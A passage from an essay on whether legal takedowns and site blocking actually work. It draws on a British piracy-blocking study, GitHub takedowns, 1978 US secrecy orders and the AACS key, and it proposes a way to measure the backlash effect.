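But this doesn't always happen. In the British study, heavy users visited other pirate sites less after the courts blocked 53 sites in 2014. Hardly any of the projects that GitHub takes down each year become famous, either.

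People remember failed attempts at enforcement because those are the ones they hear about. In 1978 the US government used a law on patent applications to order two inventors of encryption devices to keep their inventions secret. Both complained publicly, and the government withdrew the orders within months. Thousands of other secrecy orders are still in force, and the public doesn't know what most of them cover. The public may also never learn about a programmer who abandons a project after getting a lawyer's letter.

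Looking only at famous failures understates what enforcement achieves, but counting all these removals as successes overstates it. A project that disappears from GitHub may survive on a private server, and a file that few people wanted might have disappeared without any legal action.

A backlash seems more likely when a file is tiny, people already have copies, and the takedown demand goes to a website full of users who resent it. All of this was true of the AACS key. Researchers could test this by taking a random sample of the takedown notices that GitHub publishes and searching for copies of each project six months later. Nobody appears to have done this for code.
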